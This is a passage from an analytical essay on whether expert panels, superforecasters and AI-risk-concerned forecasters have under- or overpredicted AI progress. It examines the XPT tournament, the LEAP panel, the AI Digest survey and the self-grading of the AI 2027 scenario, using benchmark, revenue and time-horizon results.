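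On those readings, a group with sound forecasts would see a MATH outcome this far out on the high side about 9% of the time. To judge all four questions together, one can multiply a group's four probabilities. If the questions were independent, sound forecasts would give a product as small as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time, and one as small as the experts' about 13% of the time. The superforecasters' record would then be fairly strong evidence of a lean. The experts' record could easily be bad luck, though all four of their misses were also on the same side.

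The questions weren't independent, since language models improved quickly after 2022 and they also won the Olympiad gold. If these results count as one surprise, the superforecasters had given it roughly a one-in-ten chance and the experts one in four. Events with a one-in-ten chance happen often enough that a single case doesn't show much.

Another problem with the Olympiad question is that it was about a date, so it could join the resolved questions only if AI succeeded early. If every system had failed in 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for giving that result a 97.7% chance. Other questions about dates, including the one about a system that passes a set of tests, were still unresolved when the institute scored the forecasts. A collection of resolved date questions will therefore tend to make forecasts of AI progress look too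 slow. Without the Olympiad question, and again treating the questions as independent, the chance of misses like these rises to about 4% for the superforecasters and 28% for the experts.

The benchmark results also depend on how the question is worded. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset...* (elifland, 2022), a Metaculus question, covered the harder part of QuALITY and used a scoring method that deducts points for wrong answers. Its 36 forecasters predicted a best score of 80.6 by January 1, 2025, but the question resolved at 69.7. Their forecast was too high on the same benchmark where both XPT groups were too low, even though they could keep revising it for two years after the XPT closed. This may be because developers lost interest in an old benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it, in which case the best published score would be a poor measure of what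 the best systems could do.

Still, the superforecasters had some warning. In the written summaries of their discussions, teams noted that recent AI progress had been faster than people predicted and that other forecasters had been moving their dates earlier. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past, or that further progress would need new breakthroughs. Hadshar also compares the XPT with forecasts made elsewhere. When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus had median dates of 2028 for a weak form of general-purpose AI and 2040 for a strong form. The XPT superforecasters gave 2060 for a system whose requirements fell between the two. Those dates can't be scored yet, but they show that a much faster forecast was available at the time.

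### How much the results favor the experts

The right-hand column of the table can be turned into a measure of evidence. Suppose one person thinks the experts' forecasts were the sound ones and another thinks the superforecasters' were. The MATH result was 2.3 times as likely on the experts' numbers, so it should shift anyone's odds toward the experts by a factor of 2.3. This factor is called a likelihood ratio. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply:

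2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A ratio of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence. But if all four results reflect the same surprise, they should count only once, at the typical ratio for a single result. That is the fourth root of 65, about 2.8, so the evidence would favor the experts by less than 3 to 1. Treating the three benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as another gives about 10 to 1.

This can change which group a person ends up trusting more. Superforecasters have a good record on geopolitical questions, so someone might reasonably have started with odds of 5 to 1 in their favor. Evidence of 65 to 1 for the experts would leave that person favoring the experts by 13 to 1, while evidence of 2.8 to 1 would leave them still favoring the superforecasters by a little under 2 to 1.

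Even the figure of 65 is probably too generous to the experts, because the probability of a score "at least this high" includes scores far above the actual one. A stricter comparison would use the probability each group put close to the actual score. If both groups' forecasts had been bell curves of the same width, the four ratios would fall to about 1.8, 2.3, 1.4 and 2.9, with a product of about 16 and a typical value of about 2. The real forecasts may have had other shapes, but the example shows how much of the 65 could come from the choice of measure.

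The institute's summary features these four questions because they were surprising, and selecting surprising results usually exaggerates any bias in the forecasts. The resolved set included other indicators of AI progress, which might strengthen or weaken the case for the experts.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are in the labor force and the share of the US economy that consists of software and information services. These should show whether forecasters who were too low on benchmarks were also too low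 on economic effects. A skeptic of AI's practical impact would expect those forecasters to do better on the economic questions.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the overall scores

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
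| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected far too much progress in climate technology. The experts' carbon capture forecast was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't simply assuming that technology changes slowly.

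In all six comparisons, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. One explanation is that AI experts knew something about language models that generalists didn't. Another is that specialists in any technology tend to expect fast progress in it, and AI happened to be the one that progressed fast. The two climate questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since both concerned young industries that need cheap clean electricity and could have fallen short for the same reason. But they are a reason not to conclude from the AI results that experts generally forecast technology better than superforecasters do.

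Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores between the most and least accurate groups of participants. That is roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and it was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

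This near-tie is weak evidence about AI, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and forecasters' scores barely differ on such questions. For example, if a nuclear incident doesn't happen, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 3% forecast gets 0.0009.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The many unlikely events also help to explain this result, because predicting no change works well for rare events and slow-moving quantities. It can't have worked well for benchmarks on which scores were climbing fast. Trend extrapolation might have done better there, but the institute's summary gives the comparison only for all subjects together, so it doesn't show whether trend extrapolation beat the forecasters on AI alone.

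Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's wildly high guess, but not errors that most of the group shares. Both groups' forecasts were too low on every featured AI question, so pooling more forecasters like them would have produced a steadier forecast that was still too low.

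### Why this was not a contest between the camps

The experts' smaller misses on AI don't necessarily show that the concerned camp forecast better, because the experts only roughly represented that camp. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes beneath the institute's announcement. Most experts, then, had not attended one, while seven or eight superforecasters had. Attendance is also a loose measure of worry about AI, since many people in the movement work on other problems.

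The number of AI specialists was also small. Only five answered the question about Bostrom, and nine answered the one about a system passing a set of tests. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, adding or removing one or two people could have noticeably changed the experts' percentages. Results from samples this small can be unstable. For example, five AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, which would probably require an enormous advance in AI. When the institute asked 23 AI experts the same question in a survey afterward, the median was 5%.

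The experts who stayed may also have been unusual. One reader of the announcement suggested that academics who agree to spend months arguing online about the end of humanity are probably more open to strange ideas than most academics, and so perhaps more open to the idea of an AI catastrophe. Taking part was a less odd choice for superforecasters, who already forecast as a hobby. Nobody tested this suggestion, but the experts' high dropout rate makes it plausible that those who finished differed from those who left.

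A fair test of the camps would score only the AI questions and compare the participants who gave the highest estimates of AI risk with those who gave the lowest. The institute's featured comparison found almost no correlation between accuracy and risk estimates, but it measured accuracy across all subjects. In a later study, the institute did group people by their concern about AI, but it was looking for questions that might change their minds and did not score the 2022 forecasts.

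The tournament's full report contains one direct comparison of the forecasters most and least concerned about AI risk. In a sentence that the same reader quotes, it describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups, even though they disagreed sharply about extinction. If that agreement extended to the benchmarks, the worried participants' forecasts were also too low, and the experts missed by less because they knew more about AI or expected more of technology, with fear of a catastrophe playing little part.

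## Have expert panels kept underestimating AI since 2022?

One surprise could account for the low forecasts in 2022, but not for a second round of low forecasts by people who already knew about it. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel about AI, and results have already passed a few of the panel's forecasts. The forecasts on programming, mathematics and software tasks look too low again, but they all concern work with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest.

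### Benchmarks and everything else before 2023

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. The resulting AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasts on those 69 showed no overall bias, since the outcomes fell evenly across the ranges that Metaculus forecasters had given. But the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Pooling the subjects had hidden these opposite biases. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

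Some of these questions were poor measures of AI progress. Some computing figures came from the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the 2023 analysis when it came out. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs of the opposite bias, toward expecting progress too soon. A smaller set of questions from 2019 and 2020 tests the concerned camp more directly, because AI safety specialists answered it alongside top Metaculus forecasters. The 34 questions that resolved showed no bias, but they were too few to analyze benchmark questions separately from the others.

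### A panel that answers repeatedly

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's new project, known as LEAP, in which 339 experts answer a survey about once a month. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts take a median of 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes a question.

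The institute writes the questions and decides how they resolve, sometimes with outside specialists. LEAP isn't the project of one camp, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the panel and Murphy's co-authors include Narayanan, who has doubts about AI forecasting.

LEAP groups people by profession, not by how much they fear AI, and the groups' forecasts barely differ. In the first three surveys, 32 of 408 comparisons between professions (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. AI researchers on the panel forecast much as economists do, although Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that AI researchers overrate the technology. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Something other than profession must explain that disagreement, possibly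 the divide between the camps.

### Five programming problems

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the best score by any AI would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the final answer can't be lower than that because the question asks for the best score. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

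A reader commented on the institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. But the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI systems as a group could solve.

An expert who said 14% expected a model to solve about two of the 15 problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would still get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best result among many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. Luck could therefore account for some of the miss in the 2026 forecast. Luck does little to defend the 2030 forecast, which could prove right only if no model beat GPT-5.2's score for the next five years. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected at least 60%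 by 2030.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved only one by August and September 2025, when LEAP asked whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

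On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Live Science covered in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, the answer is "Yes" only if the Clay institute reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. Without such a report, the answer is "No". If people found the solution with AI's help, at least three of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

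The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute could matter if the five mathematicians have to decide whether the AI's part was original. However, the earliest deadline is more than a year away, and a "Yes" looks much more likely than the experts thought.

If the answer is "Yes", the experts' signed errors will be +0.9, +0.8 and +0.4 for the three dates. These errors would count as a single surprise, because one proof would produce all three. The experts had given it a 10% chance of happening by the first deadline. Their 60% for 2040 wouldn't look especially low.

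The reasons panelists gave show that some low forecasts were partly about the Clay institute's procedures as well as AI. Many pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. But the question's rules require a report of a solution, not a prize. These panelists may have misread the question, or expected the institute to say nothing until it was ready to pay.

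One specialist wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". People with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. People with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. A different company produced the proof 20 months after the statement.

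### Software tasks that take hours

Another LEAP question uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to an AI. METR then fits a curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 80% is the AI's 80% time horizon.

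The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

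Part of the jump reflected a delay in measurement. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test them all, so 1.5 hours may have understated what AI could already do in April. Still, the experts were expecting a slowdown. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months. At that rate, the figure would have reached about 6.4 hours.

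The latest figures make the medians look even lower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They put the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. An 80% horizon is always shorter, so the 27-hour figure can't be used to grade the forecast directly. But METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after May 8, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of 2026, four times the experts' median. This is an extrapolation, and the change of tasks could complicate the grading.

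A factor of four would be a large miss for the LEAP forecasts. They concern time horizons longer than 30 minutes, where a fourfold difference in horizon represents a substantial difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

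| Question | Experts' median | Outcome by early December 2026 | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% | Too low if any model improves on this |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | OpenAI has published a proof | Too low if the Clay institute confirms it |
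| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours, and probably much more | Probably too low |

### Why the first misses were bound to be low

Like the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, the questions in the table can be settled early only if AI does well. Many of LEAP's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 may be too high, but we won't know until the deadlines pass.

The questions also tend to cover the skills that AI acquires fastest, because organizers prefer outcomes that anyone can check, such as a solved programming problem. AI companies rely on such outcomes for reinforcement learning, in which a system practices and earns a reward for each correct result.

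METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The estimates are converted from models' scores on a general index of ability rather than measured by METR, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even if the gap were much smaller, a panel could greatly underestimate benchmark results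 and still be about right on AI's usefulness at work.

LEAP also asks about work, but those forecasts resolve later. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The institute had told panelists that the current share was 2%, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. By the later estimate, the experts were predicting a little over a fourfold rise, rather than the ninefold rise they thought they were predicting. If 18% turns out too low, the starting figure they were given may explain some of the error.

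### What the panel changed its mind about

Nobody will ever grade LEAP's question about AI's overall impact, because the institute considers it too subjective. But panelists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, so their revisions can be put to the drift test. The question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the average level that each group expected AI to reach by 2040, counting only people who answered both times:

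| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All the averages rose, but a sound forecaster would also have moved upward after nine months of strong results. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one level. If each person who moved by more than one level had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

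Asking the panel the same question again will be more informative. If its forecast rises again by a similar amount, after a year in which AI progressed about as fast as its members expected, then its 2026 forecast was predictably too low.

### The 23% that was not a probability

In LEAP's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid courses that AI might take up to 2030, and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for events. The average expert's answer for the rapid course was 23%. The institute at first misreported this result, one of LEAP's most quoted, as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

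The critic titotal, crediting another reader, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her correct answer to the institute's question is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Panelists may also have interpreted the question differently, since at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

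The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid course. It defended the format by saying that it needs questions it can grade, and said that the mistake didn't affect its main findings. Titotal agreed that the objection concerned one question out of 18. But the original figure can't be used to test for bias, because someone who compared "23%" with what happens by 2030 could find bias in either direction, depending on what the panelists had meant.

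Another critic objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can unload a dishwasher. A panelist who expected less still had to treat "slow" as the best match, and reading the three scenarios may have made fast progress seem more normal.

### Superforecasters are no longer the slow ones

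In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts on every AI question the Forecasting Research Institute featured. The gap was already small in LEAP's first surveys, and on one subject, drug discovery, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. According to the institute, superforecasters surveyed in 2025 predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, while experts predicted 25%.

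By spring 2026, the gap in expected impact had halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters also expected some milestones sooner. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. It reports median arrival dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming such AI arrives this century. That three-year difference is small compared with the experts' middle range of 2039 to 2065.

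The old difference has largely disappeared, but this may reflect a change in who was asked rather than people changing their minds. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament were a small group, while more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy researchers. Superforecasters also dispute how the institute has described their views. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* rejects the word "bullish" for their answers to another LEAP question, about when AI would beat them at forecasting, and says the full report is more nuanced than the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

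The superforecasters expect AI sooner, but they are also more optimistic than the experts about its effects. In the same spring survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Anyone who uses superforecasters to represent the skeptical camp can no longer assume that these forecasters are also skeptical about capabilities.

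The institute plans to look for schools of thought among the panelists, and wants to learn what the most accurate forecasters on questions like LiveCodeBench believe about other subjects. That would come closer to comparing the camps than grouping people by profession does. The survey that asked about LiveCodeBench also asked for 2026 forecasts of junior hiring at technology companies, the value of AI companies per employee and the capacity of large data centers, so more outcomes will be known when 2026 ends. If the panel was too low on programming but about right or too high on those, it will have repeated the split Metaculus forecasters showed before 2023.

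## Do people who fear an AI catastrophe overpredict AI progress?

Unlike the panels of experts and superforecasters, a few sets of forecasts come mainly from people who fear an AI catastrophe, and these don't show a general tendency to overpredict AI progress. In 2025 these forecasters were fairly accurate on benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The best-known case of apparent overprediction is the scenario *AI 2027*. Events moved more slowly than it described until at least August 2026, but it also described faster progress than some of its own authors expected.

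### A survey of mostly worried forecasters

In late 2024, AI Digest, a newsletter about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The survey also asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the forecasters expected such machines by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most forecasters had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and social media, so they are not a random sample of the concerned camp, but they are closer to one than the experts in the 2022 tournament.

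| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Direction of the miss | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too low | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low | 70% |
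| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high | 73% |

AI Digest chose the questions and determined the outcomes. Most are published figures, which left little room for generous grading, but a few are debatable. For example, the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and the best models at the end of the year might have scored higher than the one tested.

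Six of the questions measure AI progress, and the group's median forecast was too low on five of them, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. If the forecasts were unbiased and independent, at least five of the six would be too low about 11% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the group underestimates AI progress, and it provides no evidence of overestimation.

The one overestimate of progress was on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters argued that companies work hard to improve their scores on it, and that benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were mostly right, and it can't fully explain why the best score stopped near 81%. On Cybench, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to report high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny.

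The FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the result because low and high predictions offset each other. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. This group would therefore have appeared to underpredict AI progress in mathematics if AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, and to overpredict it slightly if the survey had opened afterward.

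Forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. AI Digest gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many of the forecasters who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the correct starting figure they would have predicted about $19 billion at most. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. A group that exaggerated how useful AI is should have overestimated what customers would pay for it.

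The survey also covered danger more directly. OpenAI publishes a framework that rates how much its models could contribute to several kinds of severe harm, and AI Digest asked whether the company would raise each rating in 2025:

| Risk category | Rise in the rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
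| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average forecast probability of a rise was 52%, and all three ratings that could rise did. The mean signed error is +0.48, which means the forecasts erred toward too little danger. If the questions were independent and the forecast probabilities were correct, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time. However, OpenAI assigned all the ratings itself, and a single improvement in coding could raise both of the first two.

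Many forecasters reasoned that models would struggle to devise a novel chemical or biological threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but OpenAI's rules also call for a "high" rating if a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic training, and that happened sooner than forecasters expected.

More than a third of the forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, very close to the expected 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. Many people were therefore overconfident about revenue, but all 111 ranges were for the same outcome, so the misses all come from one surprising result.

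### Short timelines and long ones

Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. On the scoring system that AI Digest used, higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks, and the second averaged +0.059. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

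The people with the shortest timelines did not do much worse than those with longer ones. But this comparison is less informative than the number of respondents suggests, because everyone answered the same five questions, so there are only five outcomes to judge them by. If benchmark scores had risen faster that year, the people with short timelines might have come out ahead.

The comparison also sorts people by when they expect powerful AI. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A direct test of whether fear distorts forecasts would compare the three-quarters who gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome with the rest.

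### Turning a scenario into a speed

*AI 2027* requires a different kind of scoring because it is a scenario in which many events happen on particular dates. Its authors convert each quantitative prediction into a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

OpenAI's market value shows how this works. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion about six months later, in October. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after less than three months. The real increase took more than twice as long, so the multiplier is a little under a half. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put it at 44% in a comment at Second Thoughts, a blog that had examined the grades.

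The conversion lets the authors average predictions about dollars, test scores and computing power. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February, they concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The individual predictions varied widely:

| Prediction | What happened | Authors' grade |
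|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | "Surprisingly slow" |
| Annualized revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Value of $500 billion for the leading company in June 2025 | Reached in October | 44% |
| Coding time horizons on course for superhuman coding by March 2027 | Close to the course from the authors' model | 104%, or 66% against the graph they first shared |
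| AI speeds up AI research | Speedup in late 2025 was about what the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 17% |
| AI becomes a more prominent public issue | No rise in the survey the authors had chosen | Their "biggest predictive error" (August) |

Time horizons get two grades because the graph the forecasters originally shared mistakenly showed a faster curve than their model produced. Actual progress was slightly faster than the model's curve, which tests what they believed, but much slower than the graph's, which tests what they told the public.

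The research speedup received the lowest multiplier, 17%, and the writer at Second Thoughts argued that it mattered most, since the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading because their starting figure was wrong. Suppose they believed that AI was making research 30% faster in April 2025 and would make it 50% faster a year later, when the true figures were 10% and 30%. The speedup would have grown by as much as they predicted, but after a year it would only have reached the scenario's starting point of 30%, so the multiplier would be zero. Their reply defends the rate of change they forecast, but they had still overestimated how useful AI already was.

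The miss on public attention matches the AI Digest survey, where forecasters expected three times as much concern as there was. The authors suspect they chose a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but people who discuss AI all day are poorly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it.

Some predictions were not numerical. The authors think they described the state of AI agents in 2025 well, though they concede a possible counterexample to one claim about safety incidents. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI companies by mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the authors have seen no sign of this.

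### How much the grade depends on the grading

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own work, and authors who want to seem far-sighted have a reason to push the multiplier toward 1. If they did, the true pace was below 65% of the scenario's, and the scenario overpredicted progress by even more. But they may have graded the research speedup too strictly. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project calls that grade "arguably" unfair to the scenario.

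The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions that the authors graded in February concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. If the predictions are first grouped into categories, the result is between 58% and 66%. They prefer to group them because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power it uses.

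Every one of these averages is below 100%, so the scenario was too fast in 2025 whichever one we use, but the size of the error depends on the choice. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would arrive less than five months late at a pace of 84%, and more than 17 months late at 58%.

The rise to 70–90% in August is harder to interpret because AI Futures Project didn't grade the same list of predictions on both dates. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including a bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well. It also replaced its single estimate of the research speedup with two, one for public models and one for models inside the companies. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from faster progress. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now,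 but a test for bias has to keep them. Otherwise, a forecaster could erase each overestimate once it was old enough.

The scenario may not have been meant only as a forecast. Lifland told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without "gaming out what that would actually look like", and that he and his co-authors wanted to fill that gap. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also describe predictive accuracy as their goal in *AI 2027*. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

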